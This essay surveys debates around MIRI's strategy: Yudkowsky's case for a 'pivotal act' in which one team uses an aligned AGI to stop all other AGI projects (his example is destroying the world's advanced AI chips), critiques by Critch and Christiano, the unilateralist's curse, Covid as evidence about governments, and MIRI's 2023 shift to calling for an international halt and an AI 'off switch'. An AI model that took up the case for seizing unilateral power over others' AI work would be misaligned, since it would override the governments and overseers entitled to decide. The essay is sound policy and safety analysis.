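### Looking for one good institution among bad ones

The plan exists because its supporters doubted that existing institutions would cope. But it requires an institution better than almost any that exists, and that institution has to draw its staff, money and legal status from the same society as the others.

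Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty. He described levels above "adequate" but advised against trying for most of them. A national government might understand the danger and give a project sanctuary, but he thought trying to arrange this would probably make matters worse. Military-grade security was hard to get without involving people who had an army, and he did not expect such people to be trustworthy commanders. The best arrangement he could imagine was a single worldwide project with vastly more computing power than anyone else and an extra ten years for safety, which he graded "unrealistic". He thought more competent civilizations might manage this but ours could not, and he feared that people who tried would only create a more dangerous competitor, answerable to bad leaders.

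So the eight steps allow a multinational collaboration, but his low opinion of actual governments rules it out. That leaves a private project, and a defender can say that one good private project is much less to ask for than a good civilization. Inadequate systems do contain exceptions, such as Boston Children's Hospital with its fish-oil feed.

Unlike the hospital, the AI project must stay ahead of every competitor, and it must be exceptional in six ways while doing so. Some of those requirements conflict. Money and computing power come from investors or governments, who will expect a say in how the project uses them, and that weakens command. Secrecy helps prevent theft, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the leaders are humble and well-meaning. A project can't easily solve these problems by merging with another, because the combined project is only as secret and secure as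 the looser of the two.

Yudkowsky called the alignment mindset dimension "the real killer". He argued that people who lack this mindset can't tell who has it. They can't distinguish people with useful paranoia from officials who make empty statements about risk, and they don't notice what they are missing. He therefore expected that if someone persuaded another rich person or government to start an AI project, it would be inadequate by default. He wrote that success essentially required trusting him or Soares, although he wouldn't rule out a project with Christiano in technical command.

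In the terms of *Inadequate Equilibria*, the knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide. A funder who accepts Yudkowsky's argument still has to take his word that he is the right expert. Wei Dai later asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, and the question applies here because the 2017 document names so few people who could.

The difficulty remained after the plan ended. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a later essay about using early AI systems to help align stronger ones, argues that organizational adequacy has to be among an AI company's top three priorities, and that being in the top seven would not be enough.

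### The research that did not work out

The eighth step was MIRI's own part. From 2017 it looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's methods, which gradually adjust a network's numbers to improve its answers. It kept most of this work unpublished.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought AGI might come.

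Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the cause. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about four times what it had spent in 2017, though part of that was for moving staff during the pandemic. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some staff set out to rescue the project, while others left. Separate research continued, including new mathematical models of what an agent is and of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. MIRI's opinion of other groups' approaches did not improve.

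The failure was technical, so it is not evidence about governments. But it left MIRI without a design to offer the leading companies. In the comments on the 2022 release of Yudkowsky's document, a MIRI staff member wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research because they knew of no direction promising enough. By the time MIRI published its next strategy update in 2024, it was campaigning for an international halt.

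### The argument for a pivotal act

The pivotal act belongs to the fourth step, a technology that ends the danger. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone, contains the fullest argument for using an aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one.

He first argues that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and published methods keep improving. He supposes that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five other groups will be too. If all the powerful groups held back together, he argues, they would gain time, but weaker groups would eventually catch up unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

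A careful group that builds only a weak, harmless AI doesn't solve this problem, because that doesn't stop the next group from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky makes this point by noting that a sponge is also safe. So while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them has to use it to stop others from building dangerous AGI.

His usual example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it because it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would need. He preferred an example he could disown because all the pivotal acts he knew of were so far from what people consider acceptable to discuss.

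He then explains why no such act was available. If an act were easy enough for a weak and safe AI, he reasons, people could probably carry it out already. They can't, because other people of about equal ability don't want to be stopped. The act therefore requires an AI that can find plans humans could not. Humans couldn't check such a plan by working through its consequences, because if they could, the AI would add little. They would have to trust a dangerously capable system the first time they used it for real, and nobody knew how to make one trustworthy. So in 2022 a pivotal act still required a solution to alignment, and MIRI's own attempt at one had failed.

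The argument for a pivotal act holds if other builders can never change their minds, but that is its least secure assumption. Yudkowsky dismisses the idea of improving public debate with AI, but he considers only a chatbot that posts well-informed arguments on Twitter. He does not consider an AI that finds evidence of the danger clear enough to convince a rival company's engineers or a government's scientists. Such evidence might not exist, and people might ignore it if it did. Still, the argument does not distinguish opposition that comes from a mistaken belief from opposition that comes from a conflict of interest.

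Yudkowsky's pessimism also affected the risks he was willing to accept. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would take an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That gamble is reasonable for someone who is nearly certain that everybody will die otherwise, but monstrous for someone who puts the danger at 10 percent.

Near the end he describes what a "surviving world" would look like. It would have had a written plan decades earlier that was not secret. Key people would look for flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to others, and half of the people who now go into string theory would have gone into alignment. He adds that many such worlds would die anyway, which fits his earlier view that the main difficulty is technical.

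### Critch on what the intention does

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued against the view that the best or only way to reduce the risk is for one team with an aligned AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, even if without violence. He thought the arguments for this view were flawed and that planning a pivotal act harmed the organizations that did so, whatever the act itself might achieve.

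*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) gives two main reasons against a laboratory planning a pivotal act. First, if a laboratory is known to want to disable everyone else's computers, other laboratories will fear that it will wreck the world by mistake and will hurry to get ahead of it, perhaps with a pivotal act of their own. Second, the laboratory would have to hire people who were willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive might wonder when one of them would decide that the greater good required stealing the AI.

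Yudkowsky's own history of the field partly supports Critch. In his telling, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis had been trying to build the kind of commanding lead a good project needs, until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". Yudkowsky blames Musk, but the episode can also be read as one group's quest for a safe lead frightening others into competing. OpenAI's founders did worry about Google, which owned DeepMind. This is a single case, however, and DeepMind's lead alone might have provoked competitors even if nobody suspected a pivotal act.

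Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but he drew the opposite lesson, that no single organization should attempt a pivotal act because any act strong enough to work is dangerous. He still thought the world needed a large change, and he proposed that many companies and states bring it about piece by piece. His example was a much more secure internet, with devices in many countries that could physically shut down computers on which a rogue AI seemed to be running. One state might design the devices while others installed them. He thought this would be safer because the world would not change all at once, and easier because nobody would have to fear a single group's sudden move. He did not claim that humanity would succeed.

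Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to a country that refused, and whether the arrangement amounted to a world dictatorship. He said he had chosen the example of destroying chips to be frank about how scary such things are. Other readers argued that a system able to recognize a rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that a very capable AI could probably hack it. They added that it would raise false alarms, and that a device controlled from the United States might have to act against a computer in Russia or China.

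The reply fairly addresses Critch's example but not his point about racing. Enforcement by many governments can also be oppressive, but governments can bargain over it in public, which a laboratory secretly planning to impose its will can't do.

In the discussion of Critch's first essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without arguing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Critch answered that Wentworth kept judging the act apart from the intention that leads up to it, and that a project capable of such an act would spread fear and panic for years before it did anything.

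Both sides had a point, and their disagreement depends on how adequate governments are. If governments are hopeless, the only plan that can work has the costs Critch described. But if they are merely slow, a laboratory that pursues a pivotal act may destroy the trust that a slower plan needs. Neither side estimated how likely joint action was, so readers largely relied on their own estimates.

*Against racing to AGI*, a later paper, raises objections beyond the question of trust. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. It also argues that the winner may not gain complete domination over the losers. This last point matters a great deal here because a leader who can't overpower everyone else can't perform a pivotal act.

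### Christiano's gradual alternative

Paul Christiano rejected the idea in a reply to *AGI Ruin* that same month. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous a misaligned AI would be, and take the opportunities that such an AI would otherwise use to grow quickly. He also thought that looking for a single decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies ought to do.

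His view depends on AI improving gradually enough for these efforts to keep pace. A reader of *AGI Ruin* explained that many alignment researchers expect no project to gain a vast lead, and expect plenty of smaller failures before any AI can destroy the world. If so, the task is to keep the careful projects ahead and catch other people's failures early. The reader agreed that a team that did gain a vast lead should carry out a pivotal act, but thought this unlikely to happen.

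It is harder to say how unlikely this is. Another reader recalled that Christiano had put the chance of a "fast takeoff" at around 30 percent, meaning that the world economy would double within one year without first having doubled over four years. Growth that fast would not necessarily involve a jump that lets one laboratory overpower the rest.

If the decisive failures come only at the end, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, smaller ones will teach people less than Christiano hopes.

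### The unilateralist's curse

Another objection would hold even if every laboratory were honest and careful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if it seems good to them, the action happens as soon as one of them overestimates its value. The group therefore acts too often, even if every member means well.

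Suppose that five laboratories can each perform some drastic act, and that the act would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. So the harmful act happens 41 percent of the time, about four times as often as if only one laboratory could do it. With twenty laboratories, it happens 88 percent of the time. If the five had to decide by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

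Bostrom and his colleagues proposed that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide. Someone who finds that others could have acted but chose not to should ask what they noticed.

Defenders of a pivotal act can reply that the laboratories read the same arguments, so their mistakes would not be independent and the unilateralist's curse would be weaker than the example suggests. They can add that only one or two groups might be able to act at all, and that holding back isn't a safe default in Yudkowsky's scenario, because other people are still building AGI.

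The same arithmetic also supports his side of the argument. If each of the six groups he imagines (the leader and five that catch up within two years) has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a deadly AI for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them launches a deadly AI is 47 percent. This is a good reason to want somebody to restrain the builders, but not to trust whoever volunteers, since the group that feels sure its AI is ready for a pivotal act may be the one that has misjudged it. A group that required several outside teams to agree before it acted would lose some speed and secrecy but remove much of the curse.

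### Who would have the right

A successful pivotal act would give one team power that no electorate had granted it, as Yudkowsky plainly acknowledged. He said the first limited AGI would be too weak to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone from building one and closely watch every other AGI project. He thought it would be simpler and safer to do any further AGI work on the original system, whose operators could then veto any use of such powers, including attempts to enhance human intelligence.

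He saw this as a reason to demand good people in command. He worried that whoever was in charge might forbid too much, or decide that digital copies of human minds were not people and so leave almost everyone who ever lives without rights. He dismissed the idea that a vote would settle the matter, writing that an appeal to democratic legitimacy defeats itself if it ends with almost all thinking beings unable to vote.

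That is a sound warning about majorities, but it gives no reason to expect better of a small team, and its secrecy would make it hard for the public to learn how the team was behaving. MIRI meant the stable period to return the largest decisions to humanity, and warned against rushing to lock in anyone's idea of the best future. But nothing in the eight steps would make the team give up its veto once the danger has passed. Supporters of the plan have to rely on the team's character for that, and for judging when the AI is safe to use.

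## Covid-19 as evidence about how institutions respond

When people argued about pivotal acts in 2022, Covid-19 was a recent example of governments facing a common danger. Scientists had warned for years that something like it would come, and governments had to act before most of the harm occurred. People who disagreed about AI had been citing the pandemic against each other since 2020.

### What governments did

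In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, from Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, graded 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first, Britain second, Australia fourth and New Zealand thirty-fifth. By the middle of 2022 the United States had recorded about 3,000 Covid deaths per million people, and Australia fewer than 400. The World Health Organization estimated that Australia and New Zealand had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than they would have had without a pandemic. The grades mainly reflected countries' laboratories, laws and plans, which were a poor guide to whether leaders would use them in time.

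Infections at first doubled every three or four days, so a two-week delay let them grow more than tenfold. Rohin Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the number governments had reported.

The vaccines were a success. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

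People also disagreed about what counted as a good result. Readers who discussed Australia in 2022 saw the same death figures, but some called its response a triumph while others thought it incompetent or oppressive, because the government had stopped citizens from leaving the country and kept restrictions in place after vaccination. One reader pointed out that China's government would come out best if deaths were the only measure.

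The other part of the record concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other germ so that it spreads more easily or does more harm, usually to learn which natural strains to fear. Nobody has settled whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility alone was reason to examine such work closely. The American government had stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017, and critics complained that federal money had reached some of the researchers even during the pause. Little changed for several years after Covid appeared. In 2024 the White House announced stricter reviews, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

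That same month, the WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States took no part. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research, and countries could not sign it until they had finished negotiating an annex on sharing pathogen samples.

### The case for pessimism

Nate Soares made the fullest argument from the Covid response in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger. Many people who expect little of today's governments hope that an AI warning shot would prompt governments to act, a hope that Soares thought Covid had already tested.

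In early 2021 he advised effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most useful ways to spend money and careers, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, which he called a practice run for AI. He told them that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed millions, it would not reach agreement in the much harder case of AI research. By 2022 he judged that despite "valiant effort" they had achieved approximately nothing.

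He thought the biological problem was far easier because governments often fund the research themselves and, in his view, the only people with a stake in it are a handful of scientists who find it interesting. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. He concluded that anyone who still counted on governments had to explain why sensible voices would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

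A defender of Soares argued that AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so a plan that relies on them needs signs that outsiders can get at least one government to do better than any government ever has. The defender thought Covid was probably the best chance anyone would get to look for such signs, and clarified that Soares was not claiming governments never do anything right.

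The 2020 essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* made a related point about learning. A slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually, should give people time to notice problems and correct them. But countries had the experience of SARS and warning signs in February 2020, and still wasted weeks in which they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. A later update to the essay added that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", though early lockdowns were known by then to work better. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home.

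Paul Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about most things, but he too wrote, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), that Covid had made him less confident that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes. In 2019 he had been "50-50" on the question. He expected no strong consensus about dangerous AI until it already posed a serious risk every year.

Christiano still preferred trying to influence policy to planning a pivotal act. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to stop everyone else's AI work could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought preferring that route required extreme confidence about the details of policy, and that Yudkowsky did not know government well enough to have it. He granted that the policy change he hoped for would be an unusual success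 by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. His example shows that someone can think less of governments because of Covid without changing strategy, if the alternative looks worse.

### The case for hope

In the public discussion of the 2021 MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky cited the pandemic as a general failure of government. Richard Ngo, an optimist whose job was to devise plans for governing AI, thought it also showed people being very wary of a new technology. He argued that strong forces already held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, and might hold back AI too. Yudkowsky complained that Ngo was taking a massive failure and looking for a way to describe it that implied the right thing would happen next time. Another reader asked why, if Ngo was right, gain-of-function research was still going on. Ngo answered that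 the opposition to technology was not rational enough to pick the worst targets, and that he was not making a firm prediction.

His answer considerably weakens the optimistic case. Opposition that stalls vaccines but not dangerous virus research could just as easily stall useful medical AI while the riskiest systems go ahead.

Several readers of Soares's essay named threats that governments had handled firmly, including the Y2K computer bug, the September 11 attacks and the loose nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union. One of them doubted that Soares was judging governments fairly, arguing that Covid will shock anyone who assumes governments are fast and rational, but that this doesn't mean they are hopeless. Another reader, in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, called Covid "just one example" and not overwhelming evidence.

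One clear failure should change a person's beliefs only moderately. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments handle half of all new threats well and that they handle a tenth of them well. A failure has a 50 percent chance under the first view and a 90 percent chance under the second, so seeing one should raise the second view from 50 percent to 64, leaving 36 percent for the first. Soares could reply that Covid was easier than AI, which makes the failure count for more. But the comparison of difficulty is in dispute. States have partly succeeded in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which is probably harder than banning gain-of-function research, so they can evidently fail at an easier task and still have some success at a harder one.

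It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried. A reader noted that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns that failed. The Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money dropped out of its spending bill, and someone who had followed the matter blamed a lack of grassroots support. A British participant concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. Another participant, who had experience of reforming institutions, said that activists normally allow six to ten years to win a significant law. The campaign to let Medicare negotiate drug prices took one foundation eight years and $100 million.

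By that standard, Soares gave his verdict of "approximately nothing" too early, because the United States has since restricted gain-of-function research. One reader asked him at the time whether he would think better of warning shots if governments restricted such research within the next year. The American restrictions came more than two years later and are weaker than the ban he had in mind, since the suspension covers only federally funded work and a later president can cancel it. They probably also owed a good deal to a partisan quarrel over where Covid came from, which is not the careful reasoning that advisers hoped to supply.

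Differences between countries offer more hope. A reader with some first-hand experience of government listed Taiwan, Vietnam, New Zealand, Iceland, Czechia and Australia among those that had acted sensibly early on. The reader argued that if ordinary governments could do this, failure was not inevitable, and that the outcome often depended on whether someone who knew what to do was advising the leaders when they panicked. Another participant wondered how much of the difference came from experience with SARS, which would explain Taiwan's response better than Iceland's. The question matters because no country will have comparable experience of an earlier AI catastrophe.

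Perhaps the optimists don't need governments to be very competent. Soares mentioned the view that AI might require only small or imprecise interventions, and said he did not really understand it. In Shah's version, regulation would probably help on balance even if it was poorly thought out, because companies mainly trade speed against safety and even random rules are unlikely to make them faster. He made an exception for a military race, which he thought could make regulation harmful on balance.

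### A danger that is fast, final and profitable

Covid differs from the feared AI catastrophe in three ways that matter here, and the pandemic's lesson changes with each of them.

Whether governments would respond to AI fast enough depends on how much time one expects them to have. Shah thought in 2020 that a two-month response was too slow for a virus but more than fast enough for AI, because he expected governments to have several years. In the first of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a scenario in which only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years before too many others could destroy the world with it. Yudkowsky called that the best case. A two-month delay would use up most of a three-month period.

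The two months also reflect only the quickest kind of response, in which governments used emergency powers they already had. The restrictions on gain-of-function research, which were meant to prevent the next disaster, took five years. For AI, prevention matters most, and Shah agreed that waiting for powerful systems to fail before mobilizing institutions would be a bad plan. He hoped people would learn from the failures of weaker systems, so the optimistic case depends on early failures alarming enough to start the slow work of prevention years ahead. The AI agent breaches of 2026 are a more direct test of whether that happens than any pandemic is.

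Covid-19 supports the optimists' claim that policy changes sharply once people can see the danger. Governments closed schools, borders and whole industries within weeks of seeing hospitals fill, though most had done little before then. Most of what went well depended on being able to respond after the harm had begun. Governments that were slow to act in March 2020 could still save lives in April, and drug companies had the actual virus to work on. A catastrophe that cannot be undone would remove most of these opportunities, so if one is the first unmistakable sign of dangerous AI, the pandemic supports the pessimists.

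The money behind AI is the hardest difference to judge. Yudkowsky granted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. In a later conversation in the series, he and Ngo discussed why AI might be different. Yudkowsky said that nuclear bombs did not produce gold up to an unmarked threshold and then set fire to the atmosphere beyond it. Ngo objected that nuclear power also produces wealth, and Yudkowsky answered that a power station has no such threshold.

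Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined that conversation, added that the treaty against biological weapons failed because the great powers cared too little to include inspections, while treaties with inspections had worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. He thought the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be a statement of safety principles that everyone signs before building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

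Covid gives mixed evidence about whether governments will act against a profitable industry. They closed restaurants and grounded airlines at enormous cost, which we would not expect from the pessimists' account of economic interests. But these measures were temporary, and many governments compensated the businesses. A lasting limit on AI would take away future profits that investors have already paid for. The gain-of-function case suggests that even a small group can protect its work when it cares intensely and the public hardly cares. On the other hand, governments did eventually ban smoking in public places against the interests of a very rich industry, though this took about fifty years from when they knew that cigarettes cause cancer.

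Governments might find it easier to respond to AI than to Covid in one respect. Covid did not threaten the survival of states, and some governments gained power from it. A government that came to believe AI could destroy or replace it would have a stronger motive to prepare than it ever had for a virus.

### Shah's demand for a general theory

In the 2022 question thread, Shah wrote that one thing that would change his mind about civilizational adequacy was an abstract theory that predicts well how societies respond to problems, especially those that get little attention. He said it should explain the response to Covid, but also seat belt rules, how governments set property taxes, and why they hardly regulate knives.

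This demanding test exposes a weakness in nearly every argument above. People remember disasters and triumphs, so pessimists cite Covid and optimists cite Y2K, but neither kind of case shows how often institutions cope. Even the reader who called Covid just one example went on to ask for the three best cases, judged by how closely they resemble AI risk and how competently governments responded. Three such cases would show that a good response is possible, but not that one is likely, because they would have been chosen partly for the competence of the response.

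A fairer method would be to choose the features first, such as a new danger with a profitable industry behind it and harm that few people have yet seen, then collect every case that has them, and only then look up how each turned out. Seat belts would have some of these features, and they show how hard it is to grade outcomes. The United States required carmakers to fit belts from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984, so anyone grading the case in 1975 would have recorded a failure.

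The theory should also explain cases it was not built for. Yudkowsky's account of incentives fits the vaccines fairly well, since companies stood to earn a great deal and trials soon showed whether the vaccines worked. It also fits gain-of-function research, which almost nobody gained by stopping. It explains the differences between countries less well, because leaders in Australia and the United States faced fairly similar incentives and acted very differently. One of Soares's critics proposed other causes, including whether the danger might reach decision-makers personally, whether a response was readily available, how suddenly the harm arrived, and whether influential advisers took it seriously. These would explain why officials do little about knives, whose harm is familiar and gradual. They also suggest that AI is unlikely to prompt a strong response until it causes sudden harm to influential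 people.

Shah's own forecast for AI was much simpler than the theory he asked for. In the last of the 2021 conversations, while discussing his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Shah wrote that he expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things". Governments' behaviour in the pandemic mostly fits this modest prediction, provided they can tell in time which things are the most risky.

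## MIRI's 2023 turn from alignment research to an international halt

In 2022, while he was running MIRI, Nate Soares argued that governments had learned almost nothing from a pandemic that killed millions. MIRI was about as pessimistic about its own field that year. On 1 April, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

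A year later MIRI began to campaign for an international halt, an enforced agreement between states to stop work toward smarter-than-human AI until people can make it safe. This plan depends almost entirely on governments. MIRI (2024) explained the change in a January strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It was an odd position for MIRI, whose goal in its first years, before Yudkowsky took up alignment, had been to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

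### Less hope in research, more hope in persuasion

Bourgon wrote that reaching and enforcing such an agreement would be obviously difficult. Until recently, these difficulties had led MIRI to put much more hope in a technical solution, in which somebody aligns an AI well enough to stop others from building dangerous ones. MIRI had since become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also become more hopeful about a political response, because its attempts to explain the danger in public had gone better than it expected.

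Neither change means that MIRI came to think well of governments. Bourgon said the new policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. When two plans both look nearly hopeless, a small improvement in one can put it ahead.

Losing hope in technical alignment probably would not have been enough to turn MIRI toward governments. Soares declared its main research program largely a failure in 2020, and MIRI began to scale back its alignment work around then. But it spent the next two years looking for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up its views. In 2023 it gained a reason to think people outside the field might listen.

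Support for a halt still depended heavily on the technical premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. One defender of the update wrote in the discussion that without this premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another imagined an AI that people could easily direct at a concrete job, such as building nanotechnology, though not at humanity's deeper wishes. The priority would then be to use that AI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. The writer would not have reduced that plan's chances at all to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree on monitoring large computing clusters. So these defenders turned to governments because they had stopped believing that anyone could carry out a pivotal act, not because they had come to prefer governments to one.

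### What happened in 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the Bankless podcast, and in March he published an article in TIME arguing that pausing AI was not enough and that governments should shut it all down. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), prompted some concerned questions at a White House press briefing. Many non-specialists reacted more reasonably on first hearing the argument than MIRI's staff had expected.

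Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, then publicly voiced their own worries. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed by the Center for AI Safety include a former president of Estonia and a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

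In November the US Senate held a private forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon attended, and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) still described MIRI to the senators as a group that studies the technical challenges of making AI systems safe.

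These events count against Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast, which placed AI well beyond the dangers that governments could understand. Ten years later a Senate leader was asking about extinction from AI in the field's own slang. But the events show only that people in power could see the danger, or at least take it seriously briefly. The chief executives who signed the one-sentence statement committed themselves to little by doing so, and they went on building more powerful systems.

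ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made it seem likelier that someone could build a deadly AI with few new ideas. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median forecast was nine years away. The public was finally paying attention, partly because of the same progress that left less time to act.

### A moratorium or an off switch

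MIRI's first choice was the policy Yudkowsky proposed in TIME, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest ones need thousands of specialized chips. MIRI wanted the moratorium to last until humanity understood AI systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless people.

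Bourgon recognized that governments might not agree to this. In that case he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided they had to. They would need to know where the chips are, for instance, and have a quick procedure for stopping work on them.

The off switch is a smaller request because nobody has to accept yet that AI will kill everyone. A minister who puts the danger at 5 percent can still want to be able to stop. One of Soares's critics had argued in 2022 that governments respond better when they have a response ready, and an off switch would give them one. Bourgon similarly wrote that policymakers might become more alarmed after a major AI disaster that people survived, and could then build on the groundwork. Soares had rejected much the same hope in warning shots fifteen months before.

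Someone still has to use the off switch in time. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that humanity probably would not survive waiting to see what happens, because a superintelligent adversary would not reveal its abilities or intentions beforehand. If that is right, an off switch helps only if something short of superintelligence frightens governments into using it first.

MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But he expected regulators to have trouble telling when it was safe to resume, and MIRI relied on governments to stop AI but not to make that judgment. Soares therefore suggested that researchers give up on building AGI from scratch and work on enhancing human intelligence, or on running copies of human minds on computers, where the risks are lower and it is clearer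 what counts as success. He and Yudkowsky thought people should leave alignment to those enhanced minds.

### Dissent about the turn

Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted that publicity and policy work could help in the short term but thought MIRI was best at research. She wanted to keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people for experiments. The research would support regulation, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. She saw a greater lack of strong technical arguments for scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies than of philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected to achieve more by influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

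She seems to have been right about the timing. Almost two years later, MIRI's own governance researchers wrote that the political will for a halt did not exist.

Others in the discussion thought MIRI was giving up too early. One participant estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. A field can look stuck until somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made it unnecessary. The participant called for more people to work from different starting points, and worried that the push toward policy would draw them away.

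A critic who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011 thought it was overconfident for the second time, first in believing it could solve alignment quickly and now in believing nobody could. The critic estimated about a 50% chance that alignment would fail disastrously and, if it succeeded, about a 50% chance of disaster anyway, and thought this was more than enough to justify a pause. But the critic also thought that if MIRI told the world alignment was nearly impossible and turned out to be wrong, everyone else who had called for a pause would lose credibility too.

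That seems to me the best criticism of the turn. The case for a halt does not require MIRI's degree of certainty, so MIRI takes an unnecessary risk if it includes that certainty in its message. Defenders of the update answered that MIRI mostly says publicly that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about it, claims a policymaker can check.

MIRI also ended its support for Agent Foundations, its mathematical research on what an agent is. A reader of the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) pointed out that the benefit of a pause lies in what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not pay for the research it wanted the time for. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, and MIRI was mainly focused on making a halt more likely.

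### Blunt speech as a strategy

In May, MIRI (2024) set out how it would talk to governments. Its communications manager feared that the usual process of compromise would make any law meant to keep humanity alive ineffective. The manager thought policymakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children.

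Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and stay within the range of opinions politicians consider respectable. It declined, mainly because it thought cautious language could not motivate measures this drastic. The manager also observed that many people at other organizations agreed with MIRI in private but watered down their views in public.

In the terms of *Inadequate Equilibria*, this is a situation in which no one can move alone. Each person keeps quiet because the others do, so an organization willing to lose some invitations can help everyone by speaking first. The rest of the strategy assumes that the relevant knowledge has not reached decision-makers. Together, these two diagnoses make a halt look more achievable than it would if officials were ignoring AI because they benefited from doing so.

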